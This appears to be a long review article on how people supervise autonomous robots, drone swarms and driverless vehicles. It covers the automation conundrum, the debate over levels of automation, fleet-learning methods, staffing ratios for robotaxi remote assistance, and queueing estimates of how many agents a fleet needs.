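In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of several decades of research, Endsley described a general problem she called the automation conundrum: as designers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable, its operators become less aware of what is happening and less able to take over when they have to. Reliability matters because people have little reason to keep checking a machine that has run for months without trouble.

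Despite the conundrum, a more reliable machine can still be safer. Suppose a robot fails once in 100 hours and its operator recovers from nine failures out of ten, so one failure in 1,000 hours does damage. An improved version fails once in 1,000 hours, but its operator is out of practice and recovers from only half of the failures, so one failure in 2,000 hours does damage. Even if the operator never recovered from a failure, the improved robot would do only as much damage as the old one.

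These invented figures treat all failures as equally serious. Engineers tend to fix common and simple faults first, so the remaining ones may be harder to deal with, as Bainbridge warned. The figures still show that a decline in the operator's skill isn't enough reason to reject a design. But that decline counts against a safety case that assumes the operator of the improved robot will still recover from 90% of failures.

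The review addresses the conundrum with a model of how people oversee autonomous systems, which includes the design of the display, the level of automation, how finely a person controls the machine, and automation that changes its level during the work. The remedies overlap with those of the collaboration school. Endsley's slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, list what human and machine teammates need to know about each other, including goals, current status, ability to do the task and planned actions. Johnson and colleagues wanted much of the same information to reduce opacity. Endsley is mainly concerned with whether this information lets the person step in, and Johnson's group with whether it lets the person and machine work together at all.

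### Do levels of automation help designers?

In an article for the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, Kaber questioned whether each level of automation affects people predictably enough for a designer to look up the right one. Other researchers replied in the same issue, which appeared in print in 2018. Kaber accepted that experiments had given inconsistent results, but he wanted to improve the levels rather than abandon them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) repeated that designers need detailed descriptions of how people respond to each level. His 2018 article had shown how one might add such detail to the standard levels for automated cars.

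Endsley and Christopher Wickens, a co-author of the meta-analysis, also defended levels of automation. According to Alonso and de la Puente's *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (2018), Endsley's reply reviewed their benefits. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens argued that researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others.

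The critics thought the idea of a level was itself the problem. Miller (2017) gave the example of an e-mail filter, which might delete one message, move another to a junk folder and leave a third in the inbox with a warning. A single level for the whole program would hide those differences. Johnson's group, which had long preferred to start from interdependence, also joined the exchange.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who test automation with professional operators in realistic simulators, most directly challenged the evidence in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They pointed out that only four of the 18 pooled experiments used anyone but students, and presented the results of those four alongside those of one of their own experiments.

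| Participants | What happened with more automation |
|---|---|
| Military personnel, outside their own speciality | Routine performance got worse; no effect on awareness |
| Active-duty military personnel, futuristic aircraft task | No effect on routine performance or awareness |
| Air traffic controllers | No effect on any of the six measures |
| Airline pilots | Routine performance improved |
| Licensed nuclear plant operators (Jamieson and Skraaning's own study) | No effect on routine performance or workload; awareness improved |

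Jamieson and Skraaning see almost no support here for using levels of automation to make predictions about complex work. In the nuclear study, operators' awareness even improved as the plant's procedures became more automated, a large effect in the opposite direction from the one the conundrum predicts.

Their table is weaker evidence against the lumberjack effect than against using levels as a design tool. Only the air traffic study measured how well people did the work by hand after a breakdown, and a single finding of no effect can't show that professionals are immune. Poor manual performance after a breakdown is the harm that matters most for people who are needed only rarely, but it has hardly been measured among people who do such jobs.

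Jamieson and Skraaning also describe organisations that tried levels of automation and dropped them. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had begun with strict definitions of levels for their pilots. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, which don't fall into a single order from least to most automated. The airlines went back to letting pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker from the oil services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found the concept of levels useful, and nobody said yes.

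Kaber also argued that designers should keep the best tool they have until somebody offers a better one. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that keeping a tool that predicts badly hinders the search for a replacement. The evidence in their table gives them the stronger case against using a level to predict how nuclear operators or pilots will perform. A level can still prompt a useful question, such as whether anyone will be choosing actions once the new system is in place, but that doesn't require a fine-grained scale.

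### More autonomous robots and better decisions

*Collaborative robots can augment human cognition in regret-sensitive tasks* (Schlafly, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to contradict the worries about people who are rarely needed. In the experiment, participants collected treasure in a virtual city while adversaries chased them. Three simulated drones searched the streets and marked possible adversaries on a small map in the participant's view. Participants wore a headset, so they instructed the drones on a touchscreen that they could feel but not see.

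Each participant played ten five-minute rounds, covering the conditions below in random order and in two versions of the city. The last column gives the *p* value for the difference in game score between each condition and playing without drones.

| Condition | What the person told the drones | Difference in score from no drones |
|---|---|---|
| No drones | – | – |
| Waypoint control | A path for each drone, with four actions per drone | None detected (*p* = 0.84) |
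| User coverage | Areas to search, shaded once for all three drones | None detected (*p* = 0.78) |
| Shared coverage | Areas to search, which the drones combined with their own choices | Higher (*p* = 0.03) |
| Full autonomy | Nothing | None detected (*p* = 0.97) |

Redirecting all three drones took 12 actions with waypoints and three with shaded areas. As autonomy rose, participants gave fewer commands and the time between their heartbeats lengthened, which Schlafly and colleagues took as a sign of more spare mental capacity. They reported no standardised effect sizes, but their test statistics imply that autonomy accounted for about 31% of the variation in commands and 20% of the variation in heartbeat intervals, excluding differences between participants. The heart measure is indirect, since stress and arm movements also affect the pulse.

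The researchers also measured the quality of each decision. At each intersection, a program looked six intersections ahead and calculated which turn had the highest expected score, using only the information available to the participant. Regret is the difference in expected score between that turn and the one the participant took. It depended on the level of autonomy (χ² = 30.2, *p* < 0.001), and people made better decisions with the more autonomous drones. Because regret was calculated from the information the participant had, the improvement wasn't simply due to the drones finding more adversaries.

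Better decisions did not always bring a higher score. Fully autonomous drones left people free to think, but the drones had no information about where a participant meant to go next, and scores were about the same as without them. Only shared coverage led to higher scores than having no drones. The difference was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and it was the strongest of four comparisons. If none of the drone conditions had any effect, the chance of at least one result this strong could be as high as 12%.

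The sample was also narrow. Thirty-three people aged 18 to 32 took part, but Schlafly and colleagues analysed only the 25 with at least 1,000 hours of video game experience, a rule they applied after collecting the data. The findings on commands and decisions have much stronger statistical support than the finding on scores, but they may not apply to people who find the game itself difficult.

### Different jobs and reliable robots

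The drones in this experiment never failed in a way that required the participant to fly them. Participants' spare capacity therefore had no downside, because nothing in the experiment depended on their knowing what the drones had been doing. In the takeover experiments, the machine failed by design, and the important measurement came after the failure.

The participants also had a different job from the drones, running through the city and choosing every turn themselves while the drones gathered information. More autonomy changed one of the four functions, how the drones acquired information, but left the choice of route to the person. The design therefore stayed on the safer side of the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues identified, so the two sets of results are compatible. Endsley and Kiris's program, by contrast, took over the decision that participants later had to make themselves.

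In the damaged building, a firefighter who gets warnings from a robot is in a similar position to Schlafly's participants. More autonomy should leave the firefighter more attention for the fire, provided the firefighter can still quickly tell the robot which floor to go to next. An operator outside who has to drive the same robot out when its navigation fails is closer to the people in the takeover experiments, and may do worse the longer the robot has run without trouble.

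A driver in a highly automated car can answer e-mail while the car steers but may then have to take the wheel. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review with a meta-analysis, found that drivers who turned to other tasks had worse situation awareness than in manual driving, both in highly automated cars and in cars that controlled only their speed and distance. Drivers can thus use the attention that automation frees to do other work better, but they may then take over less well.

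More recent work on driving does not support a stronger claim. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to pool studies of partly automated cars and described the existing findings as mixed. Some studies had found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others had found about the same workload as in manual driving.

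An employer should therefore test whether its own staff can take over its machines quickly and competently after long inattention. If the tests go badly, the machine could be made to stop by itself, as Bainbridge advised for processes that are simple and cheap to shut down. A ground robot can often stop and wait for help, but an aircraft in flight cannot.

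## Commanding groups of robots, and robots that ask for help (2018 to 2026)

Besides lengthening neglect time, roboticists have tried two ways of letting one person manage more robots. One is to let the person command a whole group with a single order. The other is to have a program decide which robot the person should help next.

### One order for many robots

The way robots are commanded affects how quickly an operator's work grows with the size of the fleet. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes this growth as command complexity, an idea from Michael Lewis's group. If the robots work independently and the operator instructs each one, effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, *n*. If the operator also has to coordinate them, as with the two robots pushing a box, effort can grow faster than *n*. If one order serves the whole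 group, effort grows more slowly than *n* and may hardly grow.

The differences are small for ten robots and very large for a hundred. The table below uses invented figures of 30 seconds for an order to one robot, a minute for an order to a group, and five seconds to check that two robots won't get in each other's way.

| How the operator commands the robots | 10 robots | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
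| One order for each robot | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| One order for each robot, and a check of every pair | 9 minutes | Nearly 8 hours |
| One order for the whole group | 1 minute | 1 minute |

The middle row grows so fast because 10 robots make 45 pairs and 100 robots make 4,950. The bottom row is possible only if software can turn one order into a hundred routes that don't conflict.

Taranta's team at the defence company Northrop Grumman built such software for OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms of small aircraft and ground vehicles for fighting in cities. The operator chooses a tactic by drawing a gesture on a map. For an "overhead scan", the software divides the airspace into regions and sends aircraft to them, and each aircraft finds its own path around obstacles. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes another OFFSET interface, in which the user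 marks where the swarm as a whole should concentrate. The computer sends this target to every rover, so the user makes the same gesture however many rovers there are. Players in Schlafly's experiment gave orders in much the same way when they shaded search areas for three drones at once.

A group order does nothing for a robot lying on its side in a ditch. Suppose a fleet of *N* robots needs *g* group orders an hour, each taking *c* minutes, and each robot needs individual help *h* times an hour for *r* minutes. The operator's work per hour is then:

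*g* × *c* + *N* × *h* × *r*

If one person gives a fleet five two-minute group orders an hour, and each robot needs five minutes of help every ten hours, then 100 robots take 10 minutes of orders and 50 minutes of help, which fills the person's hour. With 200 robots, the orders still take 10 minutes but the help takes 100. Group commands keep the time spent on orders from growing with the fleet, so the number of robots one person can supervise depends on how often individual robots fail.

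In the last OFFSET field exercise, in November 2021, one user controlled Taranta's swarm of 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Earlier experiments had put the limit at eight to twelve robots when a person directs each one individually. But over several exercises the team had found that it needed five human roles, each with about as much responsibility as one person could handle. A commander planned the mission, and an operator turned the plan into tactics. A "health engineer" watched the network and dealt with faults in individual vehicles. A field operations officer and support staff launched, recovered and repaired the swarm. The ratio of 174 vehicles to one person is accurate for the operator's job, but an army that planned its staffing on that ratio would have far too few people. Taranta and colleagues expect to need less field support as the hardware matures.

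### Swarms that do better when left alone

In many swarms each robot steers by its neighbours, so an order takes time to spread and the group takes time to settle. As a result, some swarms perform better if the operator waits before giving the next command, an effect that Phillip Walker, Michael Lewis, Katia Sycara and colleagues named "neglect benevolence" in 2012.

A swarm is neglect benevolent in a given situation if delaying an order by some amount makes the total time to settle, including the delay, shorter than giving the order immediately. Suppose an operator tells fifty robots to form a line and then to advance. If the second order comes immediately, the robots that have not reached the line set off from the wrong places, lose contact with their neighbours and have to find them again. In this invented example, the swarm then takes 90 seconds to settle. If the operator waits 20 seconds,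 the swarm needs only another 50, for a total of 70. Waiting 40 seconds reduces the remaining time to 45 but raises the total to 85.

Such a swarm's performance improves at first when the operator turns away, which reverses the start of the neglect curve. A nervous operator who steps in early therefore does more harm than with a single robot, because intervening worsens the swarm's performance as well as taking up the operator's time.

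The delay also gives the operator time to attend to another group, provided they can tell when the first has settled. That may be hard to judge from moving dots on a screen, so the display should probably show how far the swarm is from its goal. The effect depends on robots still responding to the last order, so there is little reason to expect it from a hundred robots that each drive to a separate destination.

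### One supervisor underground

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge tested how much one person could do with robots in places where radio barely worked. Teams sent robots into tunnels, underground urban sites and caves to find hidden objects and report their positions. Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues (2022) summarise the rules in *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions*. Only one human supervisor could interact with the robots, and the team had 30 minutes to set up and 30 to 60 minutes to search. A pit crew could handle the hardware but could not control the robots or see their data.

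Robots beyond radio range had to operate alone, so every team had to plan for neglect. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush et al., 2021) reports that the early designs of Team MARBLE, led from the University of Colorado Boulder, allowed very limited interaction because the fleet was supposed to be fully autonomous. At first, the supervisor could not alter the process that sent the robots' reports to DARPA.

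At the first competition, the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong kind of object or the wrong location, so the team then let the supervisor correct reports before submitting them. In one set of results, 17 reports scored, and 8 of those had the wrong location until the supervisor fixed it. Another 7 reports did not correspond to a real object. The team also added a joystick and a way to send a robot to a chosen point. Ohradzansky and colleagues did not want manual control in normal operation, but in some unexpected situations it was the only way to get a robot moving again.

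An error in the robots' orientation when they started at the gate made all eight corrections necessary. The engineers later adopted a more accurate way of measuring that orientation, so better autonomy could remove much of this particular work, as the neglect school would point out. But the supervisor could correct those eight reports only because the team had abandoned its first design, and nobody had foreseen that the reports would need correcting. Ohradzansky and colleagues give no figures for the supervisor's time, but they write that the workload grew substantially with the size and complexity of the fleet, and that separate displays for each robot reduced it.

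The supervisor's work also began before any robot moved. CoSTAR, a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, counted about 60 setup and deployment tasks for a mission with four robots, and this count rose in proportion to the number of robots. If all 60 fell within the half-hour setup period, the supervisor would have one to do every 30 seconds. Each robot also had more than 30 sensor readings and status indicators that the supervisor might need.

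CoSTAR wrote an assistant program, Copilot, to plan and schedule these tasks. With the first version, the supervisor no longer had to remember the tasks but still had to start most of them, carry out parts of them by hand and confirm the results, so the program added interactions of its own. Kaufmann and colleagues then automated more of the steps, with the stated aim of reducing the workload instead of just shifting it. The newer version retries a failed task several times before it alerts the supervisor. A person still makes the final decision to send a robot into the cave.

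### A hundred vehicles and one commander

The underground teams usually had a handful of robots, but people on a second OFFSET team, led by the company Raytheon BBN, commanded far more. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the workload of that team's two "swarm commanders" during the November 2021 exercise.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. Before the mission, the team prepared a plan in several phases. During the mission, the commander could start parts of the plan or give extra orders, such as to survey a building. The commander could pick the vehicles or let the software choose nearby ones with the right equipment. Aircraft with low batteries could arrange their own replacements. Without that, a three-hour mission with aircraft that fly for about 20 minutes would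 have produced constant requests.

Adams and colleagues fitted the commanders with sensors and used an algorithm to estimate their workload continuously. The algorithm combined measurements of cognitive, speech, auditory and physical load with modelled values for visual load. It classified 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates as overload. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams said that workload peaked for three to five minutes at a time, typically in stressful conditions such as a day with winds of 29 miles an hour. If the estimates were evenly spaced, overload would take up just under six minutes of a three-hour mission, or one or two such peaks.

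A commander's workload rose while they prepared an order and adjusted it to the situation, then dropped sharply once the order went out. Starting the ready-made plan caused no visible change in workload. Much of the thinking had gone into that plan beforehand, as it had for the programmer of the robot arm and the stuck nut. The 3.2% does not include that preparation.

This is good evidence that a trained person with good software can command about a hundred vehicles without sustained overload. It is weaker evidence about what an ordinary shift worker could do, since it comes from two commanders who belonged to the team being tested. The kind of vehicle may also matter, since most of this swarm were aircraft. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that earlier studies had found that workload rose with the number of ground robots, often reducing performance, and that aircraft meet fewer physical barriers.

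The size of a swarm also changes during a mission as vehicles fail, return or join. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how this affects the person watching. Their 34 participants saw seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

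After a small increase of two or four drones, people generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when the swarm had stayed at that size. After a small decrease, they tended to rate it the same or higher, as though some of the earlier effort lingered. These differences disappeared when the swarm changed by eight drones or more, but people then became less accurate after increases and more accurate after decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually and removing them in larger batches. Their evidence doesn't fully support this advice, because they report no significance tests and the participants gave no commands. They acknowledge that software can do most of this monitoring and that a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

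### Predicting which robot the operator would help

A person who commands robots as a group must still decide which one to help first when several are struggling. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators lost far more time by failing to notice that an aircraft needed them than by being busy with another one. A program that monitors every robot could reduce that lost time.

In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) at the University of California, Berkeley, had a program learn from the operator's choices among robots. They reasoned that a person can choose sensibly among four robots but can't keep track of twelve.

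In the first, the user drives one simulated robot through a video game with hazards and health packs, and the program records each situation and what the user did. When a robot later acts on its own, it finds the most similar recorded situation and copies the user's action. The method is crude and the robots often get into trouble, which suited the experiment.

In the second phase, the user looks after four of these robots, driving one while the other three run by themselves. The program records which robot the user chooses at each moment and learns to give every robot a score, based on its position, direction and health. The chance that the user picks robot *i* depends on its score, *s*ᵢ, relative to the scores of all the robots:

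chance of choosing robot *i* = e^*s*ᵢ / (sum of e^*s* over all the robots)

If one robot scores 2 and the other three score 0, the user has a 71% chance of choosing the first and about a 10% chance of choosing each of the others. The program adjusts its scoring to make the choices the user made as likely as possible.

In the third phase, the user has twelve robots. The program scores all of them and regularly switches the user to the highest-scoring one. In the fourth phase, it adds the user's latest driving to the recordings and retrains the robots.

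The relative scoring in the second phase matters because a person can help only one robot at a time. Suppose two robots are in trouble and the user rescues the one closer to a hazard. A simpler program that sorted robots into "helped" and "not helped" would learn that the second robot had been fine. Swamy and colleagues compared the two approaches using a simulated user whose true preferences they knew. With twelve robots, relative scoring identified the user's preferred robot 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler program and about 8% expected from random choice.

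Twelve people then tried the method. Their twelve-robot teams performed significantly better when the program chose the robot than when the participants chose for themselves (*p* < 0.001). The participants also found the robots easier to guide when the program chose, with an average rating of 4.5 out of 7 compared with 2.9. In a pilot version, the program only highlighted its suggestion and left the choice to the user, but people found this confusing and preferred the automatic switch.

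Scaled Autonomy takes over only one part of what Olsen and Goodrich call interaction effort, choosing which robot to help. Each time the view changes, the user still has to work out the new robot's situation without having seen the problem develop. This takes a moment in a game where four numbers describe a robot's state, but it would take longer in a damaged building. The program also learns the user's oversights, so someone who overlooks a certain danger with four robots will have taught it to overlook the same danger with twelve. Swamy and colleagues add that in complicated real tasks, learning which robot to help may be as hard as learning the task itself.

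### Ranking a fleet and learning from the corrections

Three years later, another Berkeley group extended the problem to several human helpers and focused on learning. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) consider a fleet of identical robots that run the same control policy, the program that picks an action for each situation. People help remotely, as they already do for some commercial fleets. "DAgger" is short for "dataset aggregation", which means adding each new correction to a single set of examples.

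At every time step, the system works through the following procedure:

1. It gives each robot a priority score and ranks the fleet.
2. A person who is partway through resetting a robot, or who has only just started to drive one, stays with it. Without this rule, people would keep jumping between robots.
3. A person whose robot still has high priority also stays.
4. Anyone who is free goes to the highest-ranked robot that has no helper. A robot with a score of zero gets nobody, even if people are free.
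5. The system adds what the people did to the examples and retrains the policy for every robot.

The researchers' own ranking puts robots that can't continue first, such as those that have fallen over. Robots in unfamiliar situations come second. To detect these, the system trains several neural networks on different parts of the data and measures how much the actions they output differ. Robots that seem likely to fail soon are third, since it takes less work to steer a robot out of danger than to pick it up afterwards.

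For a set period at the start of a run, the ranking gives fallen robots no priority, and people spend their time driving the robots that are still running. This is because an untrained robot will soon fall again if somebody sets it upright, while a demonstration may teach the whole fleet to stay up.

Hoque and colleagues tested the ranking on 100 simulated robots with ten supervisors, in three kinds of task that included walking and turning a cube in a robot hand. In all three, the robots completed more tasks under this ranking than under the alternatives. But in the cube task they needed more resets than under some other rankings. The researchers suspect that resetting the robots quickly gave hands that were still bad at the task more chances to drop the cube.

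The supervisors in these simulations were programs that already knew how to do the task. In a test with two human supervisors and four robot arms pushing a block, the new ranking still did better, but by a small margin, partly because people choose freely between equally good moves. If two pushes would both work and the person has sometimes used each, the networks will predict different pushes, and the system will request help that the robot doesn't need.

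### Return on human effort

To compare rankings, Hoque and colleagues defined a measure called return on human effort. For *M* people and *N* robots, it is the expected value of:

(*M* / *N*) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

In the experiments, the reward is the number of completed tasks. Human time is the total time all the people spend helping robots, and the 1 only prevents division by zero if nobody helps. In one comparison, the new ranking scored 8.8 times as high as an alternative.

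Suppose ten people look after 100 robots, which complete 2,000 tasks in the first week with 99 hours of help. The return is 0.1 × 2,000 / 100 = 2. By the end of the second week, the robots have completed 5,000 tasks in total with 124 hours of help, so the return is 0.1 × 5,000 / 125 = 4. The return doubled because the robots completed more tasks in the second week with much less help.

Unlike neglect time, this measure should stay about the same if a designer slows the robots down, because they would complete fewer tasks as well as need less help. But it works less well for comparing crews of different sizes. If an employer doubles the number of people on shift but the robots' output and the total hours of help stay the same, the return doubles, even though the employer is paying twice as many people. The measure is better suited to comparing two ways of using the same crew, which is how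 Hoque and colleagues used it.

In the older formulas, an intervention takes the operator's time but does not delay the next failure. When the robots learn from corrections, an intervention still takes time, but it can reduce the number of later requests from every robot that shares the policy.

Whether this extra time is worth spending depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose each robot meets a difficult kind of door once a week and needs two minutes of help with it. Supervisors spend an extra 100 minutes giving careful demonstrations, and retraining then halves the need for help. A fleet of 100 robots saves 100 minutes a week, so it recovers the time in one week. A single robot saves one minute a week and would take nearly two years. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why it can make sense to leave fallen robots on the floor in the first hours of a large deployment. Because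 retraining reduces the need for help, an employer who measures attention demand in the first month may hire too many operators for the second year.

The investment can fail. In Swamy's twelve-person study, robots retrained on the corrections did slightly better than those retrained on corrections from users who chose for themselves, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.59).

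Hoque and colleagues also assume that people always know what is happening and can move between robots instantly. The second assumption is false when the help is physical. Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell (2022), in *Traversing Supervisor Problem*, studied small farm robots that get stuck between rows of crops and need somebody to walk over and clear the way. Each rescue leaves the person in a new place, which changes how long it takes to walk to the next robot. A supervisor who always goes to the most valuable robot may cross the field several times and pass other stuck robots on the way. Ji and colleagues' program plans a route by balancing how much farther each robot could travel after a rescue against the walking time, and updates the route as robots move or fail. On a simulated farm, it reduced both the time to finish the job and the time people spent working, compared with simpler rules.

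### An estimate for ten learning robots

A robot that learns by practising also needs people to clear up after its failures. *Reverse to Advance* (Qiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reduced this work by teaching robot arms a hard task from reversed recordings of an easier one. Pulling a disk off a rod is easier than fitting it on, so people demonstrate the removal, and the system plays the recordings backwards to teach the fitting. During practice, the robot alternates between the two tasks, and each removal resets the scene for the next attempt at fitting. The operator steps in only when a reset fails.

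Qiao and colleagues timed one robot and calculated how busy an operator would be with ten:

operator load = 10 × operator's recovery time / robot's running time

| Task | Robot's running time | Operator's recovery time | Load with ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk on a rod | 2,472 seconds | 21 seconds | 8.5% |
| Mouse | 1,909 seconds | 45 seconds | 23.6% |
| Test tube | 1,365 seconds | 42 seconds | 30.8% |
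| Brush | 1,030 seconds | 23 seconds | 22.3% |

Nobody ran ten robots, and Qiao and colleagues point out that these averages leave out simultaneous alerts and the waiting they cause. At loads this low, the queues should usually be short, but several robots learning the same task may well fail at the same stage of training.

Recovery may also take longer in a real workshop. In the disk task, the robot's own resets worked 80% of the time, over a run with 60 practice episodes. If that rate held throughout, about 12 resets failed, and the operator spent less than two seconds on each. Somebody already standing at the table might be able to put a disk back that quickly, but an operator with ten tables would first have to notice the alert and walk over.

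The load figures also exclude teaching. The operator spent 15 to 20 minutes giving 50 demonstrations for each task, which made up more than 95% of the operator's total time. Ten robots learning the same task could share those demonstrations, so the teaching time per robot would be low, but if each robot learned a different task, the operator would need to give about three hours of demonstrations before the period that the load figures cover.

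## Remote staff for driverless vehicles (2020 to 2026)

Robotaxi companies now do on public streets what Hoque's group simulated with 100 robots. The cars drive with nobody at the wheel, and a much smaller number of people in an office help the ones that get stuck. At the end of 2025 companies were running about 8,000 commercial robotaxis in some 20 cities worldwide, over twice as many as a year earlier, as Salvador (2026) reports in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*. The companies have published some figures on their remote staff, but most keep secret how often the cars need help.

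### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a vehicle information or advice so that it can continue a trip when its driving system meets a situation it can't manage. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes this definition from J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving. The vehicle still drives itself during remote assistance, whereas in remote driving the person steers and brakes.

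A remote driver must attend constantly to a moving vehicle, so one driver can serve several vehicles only by switching between them while they are parked. In one scenario in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), 125 remote drivers replaced 250 truck drivers by switching trucks between trips.

Transmission delay is also a bigger problem for remote driving than for remote advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven American companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the robotaxi company's median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Sending a picture to an agent abroad and an instruction back would therefore take about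 half a second, which is too slow for steering in traffic but hardly matters for confirming that a lane is closed.

The senator's report draws on letters that the seven companies sent in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that its staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck remotely. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

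Two of the other companies keep a limited form of remote driving in reserve. Tesla's letter describes direct control as a last resort. Staff can start it only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive at up to 10 miles an hour. Tesla keeps this option so that it can move a badly placed car without waiting for a crew. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

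### From the car's question to the answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern. The car sends a question about which lane the cones close, and software passes it to a free agent with the right certification. The agent can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and view a 3D model of what the car has detected. After answering, the agent waits in a pool for a request from any car in the fleet.

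In its letter to the senator, Waymo said its agents answer the cars' requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane, or draw a path for it to consider. If the car still can't continue, a roadside crew fetches it.

Agents don't watch the cars between requests, so they start each request without knowing what the car has been doing. Bainbridge described the same problem in operators who had to take back manual control, but a question about traffic cones is narrow enough to answer from a few seconds of video.

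In this arrangement a person recommends and the computer decides, which reverses the roles at level 5 of the ten-level scale. All the companies present this as a safeguard against bad advice, but it has failed at least once. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A car that sends a question because its software is uncertain may have little basis for rejecting the answer.

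### What the staffing ratios count

Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* gives figures from Cruise, which had just grounded its fleet after a serious collision. *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), from the Swedish trade publication Elektroniktidningen, reports figures from two Chinese companies.

| Company | Vehicles per remote worker | Basis |
|---|---|---|
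| Cruise, 2023 | 15 to 20 | The company's description of its usual staffing |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | A fleet of 3,000 divided by about 70 agents on duty |
| WeRide, 2025 | 40 (10 a year earlier) | The company's report to investors |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 | Local ratio |
| Pony AI | 20 | The company's report to investors |

Tesla and Zoox did not give the senator a ratio. Cruise's figures are the most informative because the company also disclosed how often its cars received remote help. A help session began every four to five miles, and sessions took up 2 to 4% of the cars' time on the road. This is an attention demand of 0.02 to 0.04, which gives a fan-out of 25 to 50. With 15 to 20 cars each, Cruise's assistants would have been busy between 30% and 80% of the time.

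Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the company would save little by reducing the 2 to 4% much further, especially since human review was useful in some situations. A Cruise spokesperson said that cars often started a session before it was certain they would need help. Some of this interaction therefore continued because the company found it worthwhile, as the collaboration school would expect.

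Waymo's ratio of cars to agents is more than twice Cruise's, but it counts the whole fleet, including cars that are parked or charging. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. If moving cars average 15 miles an hour (an assumption), about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 23 for each agent. If Cruise counted only cars on the road, the two companies' ratios were much closer than they appear in the table.

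The ratios also leave out most of the people who keep a fleet running. In its letter, Waymo called its agents a relatively small portion of the fleet's support staff, which also includes mechanics, electricians, security guards, depot managers and the people who get cars ready for passengers. Other staff talk to riders or recover stranded cars. Counting only one agent per 43 cars would imply a loss of about 98% of jobs, assuming one driver per conventional taxi. Salvador describes a 2024 cost model by Leah Kaplan and two colleagues that put the reduction in frontline jobs at 57 to 76%. The model counts more than one kind of worker, but its estimate depends on assumptions about staffing.

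WeRide went from 10 to 40 cars per operator in a year, as the neglect school would predict if its driving software improved. Motional, another robotaxi company, told the senator that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These are shares of interactions, though, and Motional did not give the total. All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff help, so outsiders can't tell whether more cars per operator reflects better driving, busier staff or longer waits for help.

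### Thirteen people for a thousand cars

A company that knows its request rate can calculate how many agents it needs. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes an agent one minute on average. The fleet sends 500 requests an hour, which take 500 minutes of work and keep an average of 500 / 60 = 8.3 agents busy.

Nine people could do this work if the requests came at even intervals, but they arrive at random. Telephone engineers have long used a formula called Erlang C for this situation. It assumes that requests arrive independently, that the time needed for each one varies exponentially and that callers wait in one line for the next free person. With *c* people on duty and an average of *a* people's worth of work, the chance that a request has to wait is:

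*W* = *Q* / (*S* + *Q*)

Here *Q* = (*a*^*c* / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*), and *S* is the sum of *a*^*k* / *k*! for *k* from 0 to *c* − 1. The chance of waiting longer than a time *t*, when the average request takes a time *s*, is:

*W* × e^(−(*c* − *a*) × *t* / *s*)

For 13 people, *W* is 9.9%. The second factor is 0.46 for a wait of ten seconds, so 4.5% of requests wait longer than that. Service improves quickly with a few extra people, as the table shows.

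| Agents on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait | Answered within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 93% | 68 seconds | 32% |
| 10 | 83% | 18 seconds | 63% |
| 11 | 76% | 7 seconds | 81% |
| 12 | 69% | 3 seconds | 90% |
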